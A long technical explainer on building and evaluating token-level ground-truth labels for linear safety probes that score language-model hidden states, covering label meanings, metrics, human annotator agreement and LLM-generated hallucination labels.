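# Token-level ground truth for safety probes that read a language model as it writes

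## Why a label on a whole response does not show which tokens are at fault

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, every layer of the model computes a vector of a few thousand numbers, called the token's hidden state at that layer. A safety probe is a small classifier that uses these hidden states to score the text for some unwanted property, such as a false statement or usable instructions for doing harm. The model computes the hidden states anyway, so the probe adds very little computation. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, estimate that a probe on all layers of the open model Gemma 3 27B takes a few hundred thousand arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion operations per token.

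Many such probes are linear. With h for the hidden state, the score is

p = σ(w·h + b)

Here w is a list of weights as long as h, w·h multiplies the two entry by entry and adds up the products, b is a constant, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps the sum to a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b, usually without changing the language model, to minimize a penalty. This is usually cross-entropy, which is −log p for an example with a positive label and −log(1 − p) for one with a negative label. The probe is kept simple because a larger classifier might work out the answer by itself, and we would then learn less about the model from its accuracy. A linear probe recovers only what the hidden states already encode linearly, as *Grounding Probes* (2026) explains.

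Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, run a probe of this kind in the same pass that produces the text. The probe scores each token as it appears, so a system can stop generating mid-sentence. But at token 50 the probe can use only the first 50 tokens. Classifiers trained on complete responses are worse at judging fragments, and Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, argue that this mismatch is why harmful outputs are stopped late.

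A probe that scores each token needs correct labels for each token, both for training and for testing. Most datasets don't have them. The *SingProbe Technical Report* (Ant Group's Sing Team, 2026) points out that the usual safety benchmarks have one label per response, which doesn't show where the unsafe content begins.

### Copying the response label to every token

In an invented example, a model writes a 200-token biography in which everything is true except the date of birth, which takes up tokens 61 to 64. A fact-checker labels the response "contains a false statement". The easiest way to get token labels is to copy that label onto all 200 tokens, but then only four of those labels are right and 196 are wrong.

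The problem is nearly as severe in real data. For *RAGTruth*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) had people mark unsupported passages ("hallucinations") in 17,790 responses that models had written from supplied documents. The responses average 131 words, and 43.1% contain at least one marked span. Itkin (2026), in *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection*, converted these marks to word-level labels and found that only about 5.6% of words fall inside a span and that the median span is five words long. If the affected responses are of roughly average length, copying each response's label to all its words would label about 43% of all words positive, and about 87% of those labels would be wrong.

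Much of the text in a harmful response is harmless. In FineHarm, the dataset that Li and colleagues built, 46.0% of the sentences and 32.8% of the words in harmful responses to harmful prompts are labelled harmful. The sentence figure is the safer guide, because the word figure is low partly because only nouns, verbs and other content words in a harmful sentence could receive the label.

Researchers also copy labels from sentences to tokens. To get token labels for a dataset that had labels only for sentences, *CORTEX* (Furumai, Haruta and colleagues, 2026) marked every token of a hallucinated sentence as hallucinated. This keeps the wrong labels within that sentence, but if the only error in a 25-token sentence is a year, most of its positive labels are still wrong.

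Cunningham and colleagues argue that copying a text's label to every token can train a probe to predict harm on harmless words. Suppose two texts open with the same harmless words, but only one later turns harmful. A hidden state depends only on what the model has processed so far, so over the shared opening the probe receives identical input from both texts, once with label 1 and once with label 0. If p is the probe's predicted probability of harm, the total penalty at each shared token is −log p − log(1 − p), which is smallest at p = 0.5. Training therefore pushes the probe towards predicting a 50% chance of harm on these harmless words.

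More generally, if a given opening occurs in many training responses and a fraction q of them carry the bad label, the penalty is smallest at p = q. Few long texts share an opening word for word, but a linear probe treats openings with similar hidden states in much the same way. A probe trained on copied labels therefore tends towards estimating how likely a response that starts this way is to end up with the bad label. That estimate is sensible, but it doesn't show whether the current token is wrong.

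### Three things a token label can mean

"This token is unsafe" is ambiguous, and researchers have built labels on at least three readings of it.

On the narrowest reading, a positive label means that the token is part of an error. Obeso and colleagues use this reading. They give each token the label of the name, date or citation that contains it, and the probe's score represents the probability that the token belongs to a fabricated one. This can still mark a few correct tokens as errors. In their example "born in 2002", the whole phrase gets a positive label, though only the last token, "02", may be wrong.

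A label can instead describe the prefix, which is everything written up to and including the token. The label turns positive where the text first becomes unsafe and stays positive after that. The Sing Team chose this kind of label for its benchmark SingStreamBench, reasoning that harm often arises from how words combine, so a single token has no stable label.

The label can instead be a forecast of how the finished response will turn out. In *ForeSight*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) use a classifier that takes the hidden states after the first token of a response and predicts whether the completed response will be harmful, even though the first token itself is usually harmless. *AERIC* (2026), a monitor for harmful dialogue, likewise checks the hidden states for information about the continuation that is not yet evident in the visible text. The idea is older than safety probes. *Training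 Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021) describes a model that judges a solution after every token as a "token-level value function", meaning that it estimates the eventual outcome from the current position.

A short example shows how the three differ. Suppose a model writes "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1871 and studied in Paris". She was born in 1867, so the year is wrong. In this example, "unsafe" means "contains a false statement", and each word counts as one token. Suppose also that most continuations contain no error until the model has written "born in Warsaw in", after which eight out of ten give a wrong year.

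| Words | Part of an error | Text so far is unsafe | Finished text will probably be unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marie Curie was born in Warsaw | no | no | no |
| in | no | no | yes |
| 1871 | yes | yes | yes |
| and studied in Paris | no | yes | yes |

The first column of labels therefore has one positive token, the second has five and the third has six. All three columns are correct. The first is suited to highlighting what a reader should check, the second to deciding when to cut the text off, and the third to stepping in before the wrong year appears. In the biography, 196 labels are wrong if each is meant to mark an error at its own token, but only the 60 before the date are wrong if each describes the text up to that point.

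Mixing the meanings of a label has measurable effects. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, labelled the same 860,000 mathematical solutions in two ways and trained models on them to score each step. One set of labels came from a language model that checked whether each step was correct. The other came from sampling continuations and checking their final answers, to estimate whether the solution was likely to reach the right answer from that step. The model trained on step-checked labels was better at finding the first wrong step, with an average score of 46.5 against 40.1, but slightly worse at picking the best of eight complete solutions, at 65.3 against 65.9. A model trained on human step labels showed the same reversal more strongly, scoring 56.5 and 64.9 on the two tests, though that comparison is less clean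 because its training problems were different.

Some labelling schemes deliberately combine more than one meaning of "unsafe". The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a search for the token at which a response turns unsafe. The search starts by sampling continuations to forecast whether harmful text will follow. A model may write something harmful after an innocent token, so the forecast alone can place the turning point too early. A language model therefore also judges the prefix as it stands, and the token counts as unsafe only if the two methods agree.

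### Measuring a probe

The probe flags every token that scores above a chosen threshold. Precision is the share of flagged tokens that are truly positive. Recall is the share of truly positive tokens that the probe flags. The false positive rate is the share of truly negative tokens that it flags.

On the Curie sentence, a probe that flags only "1871" scores perfectly on these measures if the label means "part of an error". Against the prefix labels, its precision is still 1, but its recall falls to 1 in 5. A probe that matches the forecast labels exactly has a recall of 1, a precision of 1 in 6 and a false positive rate of 5 in 11 when scored against the error labels. In both cases, only the labels have changed. So we can't rank two probes by a score of 0.9 in one paper and 0.8 in another unless the labels mean the same thing.

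Plain accuracy, the share of all tokens classified correctly, is misleading because so few tokens are bad. In the biography, a probe that labels every token "fine" is right on 196 of 200 tokens, so its accuracy is 98% even though it catches none of the four bad ones. A probe that catches all four with a false positive rate of 10% wrongly flags about 20 good tokens, so its accuracy is only 90% and its precision is about 17%.

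Whole-response scores can mislead in the same way. On one of the test sets in Wang and colleagues' paper, a text classifier and the paper's own method both reach 98.94% accuracy. The other reported scores fit a test set of 94 responses with exactly one harmful response, which the classifier missed and the paper's method caught while raising one false alarm. F1 (a combination of precision and recall, apparently averaged over the harmful and harmless classes) is 83.06 for the method and 49.73 for the classifier, a large gap that comes from the one harmful response.

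AUC needs no threshold and doesn't depend on how rare the positives are. It is the chance that a randomly drawn positive scores above a randomly drawn negative, counting ties as half, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1. Because it ignores rarity, it can be high even when most alarms are false. Itkin's detector, which works from the text and outside models rather than from hidden states, reached a token AUC of 0.845 in one run with an F1 of only 0.242. Some of that gap comes from the threshold, because training gave the rare positive words extra weight, which makes a cut-off of 0.5 flag too many words. But with 5.6% positives, even a false positive rate of 10% would produce more false alarms than there are errors.

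The meaning of an AUC depends on what it ranks. Response AUC compares whole responses, each usually represented by its highest token score. Token AUC compares single tokens using token labels. Obeso and colleagues use a unit in between. They give each name or date the highest token score inside it and compare only these scores. For a linear probe on Llama-3.3-70B, this gives an AUC of 0.87 and a recall of 65% at a 10% false positive rate. Both figures exclude the background words between the names.

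A probe can have a high response AUC without being able to locate the bad tokens in a response. Suppose a probe gives 0.9 to every token of a bad response and 0.1 to every token of a good one. Its response AUC is 1, and its token AUC can also be high. If we pool the tokens of the flawed biography with those of nine flawless ones of the same length, the 4 bad tokens tie with 196 good ones and beat the other 1,800. Counting each tie as half, the token AUC is (1,800 + 98)/1,996, or about 0.95, even though the probe gives every token in the flawed biography the same score. Testing location requires comparing tokens within the same response, or at least including plenty of responses that start well and go wrong later.

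The probe that best classifies whole responses can be the worst at classifying tokens. The Sing Team trained four probes on the same model and data, changing only the training method. Kelp, a method from Alibaba, had the highest average response AUC of the four, 0.991, and the lowest average token AUC, 0.919. Copying the response label to every token gave 0.974 and 0.923, so copying does only moderate harm. These averages combine two kinds of token label, because SingStreamBench labels prefixes and FineHarm labels individual words. Kelp trails the team's own probe by 0.05 in token AUC on SingStreamBench but by only 0.004 on FineHarm. The different labels may partly explain why the gap is larger on SingStreamBench, though the texts differ as well.

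### Where token labels come from

People can mark the wrong spans in a response, which gives direct human judgement, limited by how far the markers agree. Language models can mark many more responses, but their labels are only as good as the marking model. An experimenter can insert an error at a known position, but it may not resemble the errors models make on their own. Sampling continuations from each prefix shows how the text tends to continue, which is evidence for a forecast but only indirect evidence of an error. All four methods leave some label noise, which is the difference between the labels and the truth. Multiple-instance learning trains token scores from response labels alone, but checking whether the scores peak in the right places requires token labels from one of the other methods.

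## Spans marked by people, and how far the markers agree

The most direct way to get token labels is to have people read the text and highlight what is wrong with it. For RAGTruth, Niu and colleagues showed annotators the source documents and six models' responses to them on one page of Label Studio, an annotation tool. The annotators had degrees in English, communications or a related field and earned $25 an hour. Two people marked each response independently, with a third review where their marks differed considerably. A highlight can end in the middle of a word, so Itkin counts a word as hallucinated if more than half of its characters lie inside a marked span.

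What the labels mean depends largely on the written guidelines. RAGTruth's annotators had to mark details that the source documents don't support, even details that may be true. If the source never mentions payment, for example, a model's claim that a restaurant takes credit cards counts as a hallucination. Unsupported spans that may be true carry an extra tag so that users can drop them, and anyone training a probe to detect false statements probably should.

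Guidelines also differ on how long a mark should be. Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Span Annotators*, asked for the longest continuous span, covering the whole fact rather than a single word. Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026), in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, partly used Error Span Annotation, which only requires a highlight to cover the general area of a translation error. Because annotators using this scheme don't try to mark the exact token, their labels can't show whether a probe peaks on it.

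When several annotators mark the same text, their marks can be merged by majority vote or kept as the share of annotators who marked each token. Suppose three people read "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1871 and studied in Paris", where only the year is wrong. One marks "1871", another "in 1871" and another "born in Warsaw in 1871". A majority vote keeps "in 1871". The shares are 1 for the year, 2/3 for the "in" before it and 1/3 for "born in Warsaw". The organizers of Mu-SHROOM, a competition to locate hallucinated spans in model answers, scored entries on how well their spans overlapped the majority's and how well their probabilities correlated with the shares. A probe trained on shares learns to estimate what fraction of annotators would mark a token, which can differ from the chance that the token is wrong.

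### Measuring agreement

Most span studies report agreement between two people as an F1 score. We treat one person's marks as the answer key, calculate the other person's precision P and recall R against it, and combine them as

F1 = 2PR/(P + R)

Swapping the two people swaps precision and recall, so F1 stays the same. The score depends heavily on what counts as a match. For span-overlap F1, a mark matches if it shares at least one character with a mark by the other person. Character F1 measures how much of the marked text the two people share. If each person made one mark, it is twice the number of shared characters divided by the sum of the two marks' lengths.

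Suppose the first annotator marks only "1871". The table compares three possible marks by a second annotator.

| Second person's mark | Span-overlap F1 | Character F1 | Words labelled alike | Cohen's kappa over words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "1871" | 1 | 1 | 12 of 12 | 1 |
| "born in Warsaw in 1871" | 1 | 0.31 | 8 of 12 | 0.23 |
| "Paris" | 0 | 0 | 10 of 12 | −0.09 |

In the middle row, both people found the same error and differ only on where it begins, so span-overlap F1 is 1. Character F1 is only 8/26, or 0.31, because the marks are 4 and 22 characters long and share 4 characters. The percentage of words labelled alike is misleading here. It is 67% for two people who found the same error and 83% for two who found different ones, because it counts every word that both left unmarked as agreement.

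Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would arise by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

In the middle row, the first person marked 1 word in 12 and the second marked 5 in 12. Two people marking words at random at those rates would agree on (1 × 5 + 11 × 7)/144, or 57%, of the words. These two agreed on 67%, so kappa is (0.67 − 0.57)/(1 − 0.57), or about 0.23.

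Kasner and colleagues argue that kappa doesn't suit span marking, because it needs a fixed list of items and people who mark spans choose their own. Using words as the items gets around this, but then one long highlight counts as many separate disagreements. They use a coefficient called gamma instead. It pairs up the two people's spans in the best possible way, measures how far the pairs differ in position and category, and compares this "disorder" with what chance would produce:

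γ = 1 − (observed disorder)/(disorder expected by chance)

Gamma is 1 when two people's marks are identical and about 0 when they agree no more than chance. It is undefined when one person marks nothing, which is often the right answer for a correct text. For those texts, Kasner and colleagues add a score of 1/(1 + n), where n is the number of marks the other person made. The score is 1 if neither person marks the text and 0.25 if one person makes three marks and the other makes none.

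### The main corpora

RAGTruth has some of the best agreement figures for spans marked by people. Its two annotators agreed on 91.8% of responses and 78.8% of spans. These are raw rates, but agreement on responses is still high after correcting for chance. If each annotator found a hallucination in about 43% of responses, the final rate in the corpus, they would agree on about 51% of responses by chance, and kappa would be about 0.83.

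The task also made it unusually easy for annotators to agree. Niu and colleagues chose questions about daily life, kept only three source passages for each, and limited the business data to a few fields such as parking and Wi-Fi. The source material was on the same page as the response, and the rule about unsupported details meant that annotators didn't have to look anything up. Much of the evidence depends on this one corpus. Furumai and colleagues know of no other public benchmark for answers written from retrieved documents with human-marked spans fine enough to test single tokens.

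Mu-SHROOM covers 14 languages, and 43 teams took part. *SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025) lists high disagreement between annotators over the spans as one of the main remaining difficulties. This disagreement makes the published shares of annotators who marked each span more useful than they would be in a corpus where nearly everyone agreed.

Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues (2025) built the HalluEntity dataset in *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?* from 157 biographies written by ChatGPT, each with a list of short facts already labelled true or false. GPT-4o, rather than an annotator, divided the text into small units and carried the labels over to them. The researchers then checked and corrected the output. In "He was born on March 9, 1941, in Ramos Mejia", the date is right but the place is wrong, so only "Ramos Mejia" is labelled hallucinated. The dataset has 18,785 units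 averaging 1.63 words, and 15% of them are hallucinated.

Correcting proposed labels takes less work than marking from scratch, but the person doing it isn't an independent marker and may let a plausible mistake through. "Entity" is also a loose term here, covering phrases such as "strategic thinking", and even words like "he" and "on" count as correct units. A detector's measured performance can therefore improve when it gives low scores to words that could hardly be false.

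A probe that learned only a word's position in the sentence or response would also do better than guessing on both HalluEntity and RAGTruth. In HalluEntity, the hallucination rate is 9% in the first six words of a sentence and 36% in the last six. In RAGTruth's question answering and summaries, hallucinations cluster towards the end of the response.

### Whether there is an error, and where it ends

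Almaghout and colleagues report both span-overlap and character F1 for the same marks, which makes it possible to separate these two disagreements. They compared repeated rounds of human marking with four language models on three sets of translations. One was their own collection of long web texts in 70 language pairs, which professional annotators marked in two rounds. The other two came from the 2023 and 2025 editions of WMT, a yearly machine translation competition.

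| Texts | People, span overlap | People, characters | Models and people, span overlap | Models and people, characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web texts, 70 language pairs | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.23 to 0.33 | 0.16 to 0.25 |
| WMT 2023, 2 language pairs | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.39 to 0.44 | 0.27 to 0.39 |
| WMT 2025, 14 language pairs | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.30 to 0.31 | 0.16 to 0.18 |

Span-overlap F1 counts two spans as a match if they share even one character, so imprecise boundaries can't explain a score of 0.36. In most cases, one person marked a place that the other left unmarked. Counting characters lowers the score only to 0.28, which suggests that boundaries account for the smaller part of the disagreement. The annotators also agreed poorly on which texts were free of errors, with an F1 of 0.18. Almaghout and colleagues think the length of the texts is a likely reason, because several paragraphs of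 nearly perfect translation almost always contain some small imperfection that one person would mark and another would let pass.

In the 2025 data, the models' scores fall by almost half between the two measures, while the human score barely changes. One language pair may account for part of this gap, so the gap may not be entirely due to models being bad at boundaries. About 60% of the translations into Egyptian Arabic were in Modern Standard Arabic instead. Annotators were told to highlight all of such a text and score it zero, so two people who followed the instructions would overlap perfectly. The models had the same instructions but still gave these translations high scores.

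In RAGTruth, by contrast, annotators nearly always agreed on whether a response contained a hallucination but agreed less often on the spans. They may have disagreed about where spans started and ended, or they may have had more chances to differ when a response contained several errors.

Boundaries matter more once spans become token labels. In Itkin's version of RAGTruth, a word that follows a hallucinated word is also hallucinated 90.2% of the time, so roughly one marked word in ten is the last of its span, and about as many are the first. If the annotators had judged every fact the same way but drawn each span one word shorter at both ends, nearly a fifth of the positive labels would have changed.

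Some boundary disputes have no right answer because the error lies in how two parts of a sentence fit together, not in any single token. In one RAGTruth example, the source recommends 3D ultrasounds between 20 and 32 weeks and adds that the best pictures come between 24 and 30 weeks. The response advises booking "between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy for the best pictures", and the annotators marked that whole phrase. Someone else might mark only the two numbers, since changing them would fix the sentence. Another person might mark only "for the best pictures", since deleting it would also fix the sentence. These last two marks share no characters, so even span-overlap F1 would be 0, although both people had noticed the same mistake.

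Fixing the units in advance avoids most disagreement about where a span starts and ends. Obeso and colleagues scored each name, date or citation as a whole and had a person check 50 of the labels. The Qwen3Guard team asked people to label sentences in a test set. However, labels like these don't show which token within the unit is wrong.

### People and language models on the same texts

Kasner and colleagues compared people with six language models from late 2024 and early 2025 on three tasks. The models looked for errors in short texts written from data (weather forecasts, phone descriptions and football reports), for errors in translations into nine languages, and for 18 propaganda techniques in news articles. For the first task, the researchers tested 230 crowdworkers on five texts. Fifty passed, and 45 of those did the task.

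On the texts written from data, OpenAI's o3-mini came closest to the crowdworkers, with an F1 of 0.33 when the error categories had to match. When they didn't have to match, its F1 was 0.46, which is more relevant to a probe that only separates good tokens from bad. The better models agreed with the crowdworkers about as well as two crowdworkers agreed with each other. Marking a thousand texts cost $3.60 with o3-mini and about $500 with people. Propaganda was harder, and the best model reached a gamma of only about 0.20 against the final marks of the expert annotators who made that dataset. The annotators themselves had reached 0.31 before they discussed their differences.

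Agreeing with people as well as they agree with each other is a high standard only if the people mark accurately. Kasner and colleagues therefore judged a sample of marks themselves. On the texts written from data, they rated 49 of 108 human marks fully correct, against 52 of 108 model marks. Another 17 human marks were on a real problem but had the wrong category, and 31 were simply wrong. They sampled the model marks evenly across categories, so the totals don't give the models' usual error rate.

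The people also missed a lot. Human marks overlapped with only about half of the text in the model marks that the researchers judged correct, including marks from the propaganda task. Scoring against the human marks would count a probe's correct flags on the rest as false alarms.

Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025), in *Real-World Summarization*, also found low agreement when two groups of crowdworkers marked errors in the same short hotel descriptions, which a language model had written from longer ones. For the longer source descriptions, the groups made similar numbers of marks, 176 and 154, but F1 between them was only about 0.20 when the error type had to match and 0.34 when it didn't. For the shorter source descriptions, it was 0.11 and 0.28. On that shorter set, GPT-4o agreed with each group about as well as the groups agreed with each other, with F1 scores of 0.27 and 0.29 ignoring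 error type, but it annotated very differently, making 298 marks where the groups made 144 and 161.

All of these models are well behind the current best, and Almaghout and colleagues switched reasoning off for two of the four they tested. The gaps between models and people may well be smaller now, but the disagreement among the people won't have changed.

### Careless work, or no single truth?

Low agreement can mean that annotators made mistakes about a definite truth, or that the text and the guidelines leave the answer open. Suppose each text has a definite set of errors, each annotator independently finds a share r of them, and a share q of each annotator's marks is correct. If false marks never coincide, a mark by one annotator matches a mark by the other with probability q × r, which is also their span-overlap F1. With both shares at 0.6, F1 is 0.36, the same as for the professional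 annotators on the web texts, so a score that low could come from mistakes alone.

The hotel study fits this explanation quite well. Only 24% of the crowdworkers passed attention checks that contained obvious errors, despite a bonus for passing. In-house experts reviewed 60 marks and found no error in 32 of them. The researchers suspect that annotators who couldn't quickly find a detail in a long description marked it as unsupported. If only 28 marks in 60 are real, q is about 0.47, and F1 could not exceed that even if both groups found every error. Mistakes of this kind could account for most of the disagreement, though 60 marks is a small sample.

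Almaghout and colleagues also found signs of faulty work by professionals. For translations from English into Hindi and Thai, the quality scores from the two human rounds agreed at about chance level or worse, while Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed much better with one round than with the other. They suggest using models this way to find rounds that need checking. This is reasonable, but the round that agrees less with the model could also be the one where people noticed something the model can't detect, as in the Egyptian Arabic case.

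Seven of Kasner and colleagues' team marked the same 12 texts using guidelines the team had written, and their agreement averaged an F1 of 0.444, with a gamma of 0.399. The team required crowdworkers to score an F1 above 0.5 against its own marks. The two figures come from different selections of texts, but the crowdworkers may have been held to a higher standard than the researchers met among themselves. Some of the researchers' disagreement was probably over which of six categories to choose, and the rest is hard to attribute to carelessness or to misunderstanding the task.

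Some researchers treat disagreement as information. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025) reports on a competition in which systems had to predict how opinions divide, or how each annotator would answer. In one of its datasets, four to six people rated each of 7,036 conversational replies for sarcasm on a scale from 1 to 6. Schmidtová and colleagues similarly took an older set of hotel texts, with about 20 usable judgements each, and tested automatic measures against the percentage of people who saw a hallucination. They used disagreement as a signal in one half of their paper and complained about it as noise in the other, and both approaches seem right for the data in question.

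Adding annotators can help separate slips from differences in standards. If each person independently finds a real error 70% of the time, a majority of five will find it about 84% of the time, and a larger group will do better still. Where the guidelines leave a case open, the vote may stay near an even split however many people take part. But a hard-to-spot error can also split the vote, so it's better to show annotators the marks they didn't make, with the reasons for them, and ask whether they accept them. Those who agree that they missed an error made a slip, while those who still disagree probably have a different standard.

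Kasner and colleagues came close to such a test when they reviewed the human marks. They judged 31 of the 108 marks wrong and only 7 undecidable, which suggests that mistakes are the main cause. But only one person judged each mark, so some of the apparent errors could have been differences in standards.

When a factual claim can be checked against a source, a name or date in it is usually either right or wrong, so low agreement is mostly a reason to check the labels again. How many of the surrounding words count as part of the error is a convention, which the guidelines should fix before anyone starts marking. But careful people can disagree about whether a passage contains propaganda or a small flaw of style at all. In those cases, a yes-or-no label on each token discards information about the disagreement, and the share of annotators who marked the token is a better target for a probe.

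## Spans marked by language models: invented entities and reasoning errors

Having people carefully mark thousands of long responses is slow and expensive. Kasner and colleagues found that a language model can do the marking for a small fraction of the price. A model with web search can also look up facts that few annotators would know. Obeso and colleagues used a language model to label the training data for their probes, which detect invented names, dates and citations. They also audited the labels in enough detail to show where this kind of labelling goes wrong.

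### Looking up every name and date

The prompts have to make a model produce many factual claims, some of them false. Obeso and colleagues started from LongFact, a set of 2,280 fact-seeking questions, and added LongFact++, which is about ten times larger. LongFact++ includes 20 questions on each of 1,000 narrow topics, 500 requests for biographies, about 1,000 questions that ask for references and 500 about landmark American court cases. It uses landmark cases because the models refused too often when asked about less famous ones, and a refusal contains nothing to label. Each question ends with a request for as many specific names, numbers, dates and places as possible.

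Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model with access to web search, then reads each response. It copies out the people, organizations, places, dates, quantities and citations, looks them up, and labels each one "supported", "not supported" or "insufficient information". Under its instructions, an entity is correct only if it is both real and right in its context, so a real year attached to the wrong event fails. It is also instructed to ignore small technicalities and to choose "insufficient information" rather than guess when a detail is obscure.

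The annotating model can itself hallucinate. In one example, it flagged the amount Accel Partners invested in Facebook as wrong, although the response never mentioned Accel Partners. Obeso and colleagues therefore keep an annotation only if the text it quotes appears word for word in the response. This check removes invented quotations but does not catch wrong labels on real ones.

Each token then takes its entity's label, and tokens outside any entity count as negatives. "Not supported" and "insufficient information" both become positive labels. A positive label therefore means that the annotator didn't confirm the detail, though it may still be true.

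Data from the interpretability company Goodfire gives an idea of how much this matters. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) gave the LongFact++ prompts to Gemma 3 12B and had Gemini 2.5 Pro check the answers. Gemini classified 65.5% of nearly 5 million entities as supported, 22.9% as not supported and 11.6% as "insufficient information". If we merged the last two groups, as Obeso and colleagues do, about a third of the positive labels would be on details that Gemini hadn't shown to be wrong. The share in Obeso and colleagues' own data may be lower, because Prasad and colleagues checked each entity twice and also counted conflicting verdicts as "insufficient information". Still, a probe trained on labels like these can gain accuracy by recognizing obscure details as well as false ones.

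### Real entities in false relations

Earlier fact-checking systems, such as SAFE, break a response into separate claims and check each one against search results. They have to reword a claim to make it stand on its own. For example, "She moved there in 1891" becomes "Marie Curie moved to Paris in 1891", and the words no longer line up with the tokens the model wrote. A claim is also incomplete until the sentence ends. An entity, by contrast, is a short stretch of the original text with fairly clear boundaries, and a probe can score it as soon as the model has written it.

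But many errors are in the relation between entities. In the invented sentence "Marie Curie taught Albert Einstein in Zurich", both people and the city are real, but the claim that she taught him there is false. Obeso and colleagues gave the annotator some freedom in what counts as an entity, and it often handles such cases by marking a whole phrase. For example, it marked "elected to the National Academy of Sciences in 1946", where the academy exists but the election may not have happened.

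Most spans are still short, with a median of 5 tokens, and about one in ten is longer than 13. Marking phrases catches errors that a strict list of names and dates would miss, but it also gives positive labels to tokens that aren't wrong in themselves.

### Training on spans wider than the error

The training penalty makes some allowance for this. Obeso and colleagues minimize

L = (1 − ω) · Σᵢ wᵢ · CE(yᵢ, pᵢ) + ω · Σₛ CE(yₛ, highest pᵢ in span s)

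where CE(y, p) is the cross-entropy between a label y and a score p. The first sum runs over all tokens. A token inside an entity has a weight wᵢ of 10 and any other token a weight of 1, because the background tokens would otherwise dominate. The second sum, the span-max term, runs over the entities and uses only the highest token score in each. During training, ω moves from 0 to 1, so the penalty shifts from the first sum to the second.

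In the "born in 2002" example, the four tokens are "born", "in", "20" and "02", and only the last is wrong. A probe gives them scores of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. The whole span has a positive label, so the first sum before weighting is 2.30 + 2.30 + 1.61 + 0.11 = 6.32. Nearly all of that comes from low scores on tokens that contain no error. The span-max term is only 0.11, because one token scores high. If the date had been right, the span-max term would have been 2.30 for the same scores and training would have lowered the highest one, since the penalty on a correct span is low only when all its tokens score low.

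Training on the span-max term alone would start poorly, because the term gives a signal to only one token per span, and early in training that token is more or less arbitrary. The token-by-token sum keeps early training stable by giving every token a signal.

The formula's span-max term is equally low whether the probe peaks on "born" or "02", so neither the labels nor the penalty can show whether the peak is in the right place. Once ω reaches 1, the first sum disappears, which removes every penalty for high scores on background tokens. The main evaluation ignores those tokens too, so it wouldn't detect a probe that often fires between entities.

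### How well the probes detect what the annotator flags

Obeso and colleagues compare their probes with three measures of the model's uncertainty. Perplexity is high when the model gave a low probability to the token it wrote. Entropy is high when the model spread its probability over many possible next tokens. For semantic entropy, they sample ten continuations from just before the entity, group those with the same meaning and measure how evenly the continuations spread over the groups.

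They train a second kind of probe with LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to the language model's layers. These matrices change the hidden states that the probe reads and usually the model's output. The results below are for the LongFact test questions, with recall measured at a 10% false positive rate.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B, AUC | Llama-3.1-8B, recall | Llama-3.3-70B, AUC | Llama-3.3-70B, recall |
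|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.76 | 36% | 0.71 | 30% |
| Entropy | 0.74 | 29% | 0.71 | 30% |
| Semantic entropy | 0.72 | 27% | 0.71 | 39% |
| Linear probe | 0.85 | 59% | 0.87 | 65% |
| LoRA probe | 0.89 | 68% | 0.90 | 72% |

The probes outperform the uncertainty measures by a wide margin, including on HealthBench, a set of medical questions that the training data didn't include. The two probes on the 70B model reach AUCs of 0.87 and 0.91 on HealthBench.

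LoRA makes the probe more accurate but can worsen the model's answers. Without any safeguard, GPT-4.1 judged the altered 8B model's answers better than the original's in only 36% of comparisons. With a penalty for departing from the original model's output probabilities, the figure rose to 53%, and the AUC stayed at 0.89.

The probes also work on text that another model wrote. Across five models, a LoRA probe's AUC usually fell by only 0.02 to 0.04 when the probed model read another model's responses instead of its own. Much of what these probes detect must therefore be detectable from the text alone, without an internal signal that the writing model was guessing. This makes the released labels useful for probes on other models. The result is also consistent with the probes partly learning which kinds of detail the annotator tends to flag.

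### What the label audits can and can't show

In one audit, people looked up a random sample of 50 extracted entities without seeing the annotating model's labels, and they agreed with the model on 42 (84%). Because the sample is small, the 95% Wilson interval is wide, from about 71% to 92%. If the people and the model each labeled 65% of entities as supported, as in Goodfire's data, they would agree on about 55% by chance, and Cohen's kappa would be about 0.65. The sample included only entities that the model had extracted, so the audit does not measure how many errors the model missed.

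Inserting known errors into text can reveal which ones an annotation pipeline misses. Obeso and colleagues had a language model paraphrase Wikipedia passages in a conversational style and insert subtle mistakes, such as a wrong date or a misattributed quotation, at recorded positions. The annotation pipeline caught 729 of the 904 errors inserted in 100 passages, or 80.6%.

The pipeline gave the right verdict all 729 times it extracted a span that overlapped an inserted error, so all 175 misses were errors in text it never extracted. The tokens of a missed error count as correct background in training, and the error is left out of testing because only extracted entities receive a score. Prasad and colleagues split the work into two steps and told the extracting model to err toward too many candidates, which should reduce such misses.

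The pipeline also flagged 15.8% of the entities it extracted from unchanged text. Because true entities usually outnumber false ones, wrong flags at this rate can make up a large share of the "hallucinated" labels. Suppose that 20 of every 100 extracted entities are false and that the annotator flags them all. It would also flag about 13 of the 80 true ones, so 13 of its 33 "hallucinated" labels would be wrong. These labels would be much less reliable than the "supported" ones, even though 87% of all labels would be right, which is close to the 84% agreement with people.

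The audit's record of errors comes from the edits themselves, not from anyone's judgement. But its text is drawn from Wikipedia, where facts are easy to look up, as Obeso and colleagues point out. The annotator's perfect record on inserted errors may not carry over to obscure false claims that a model produces by itself. The 15.8% could be too high, because if the paraphrasing model introduced a mistake of its own, the audit would count a correct flag on it as a false alarm. It could also be too low for more obscure topics, where an annotator that fails to confirm one true entity in six from Wikipedia may do worse.

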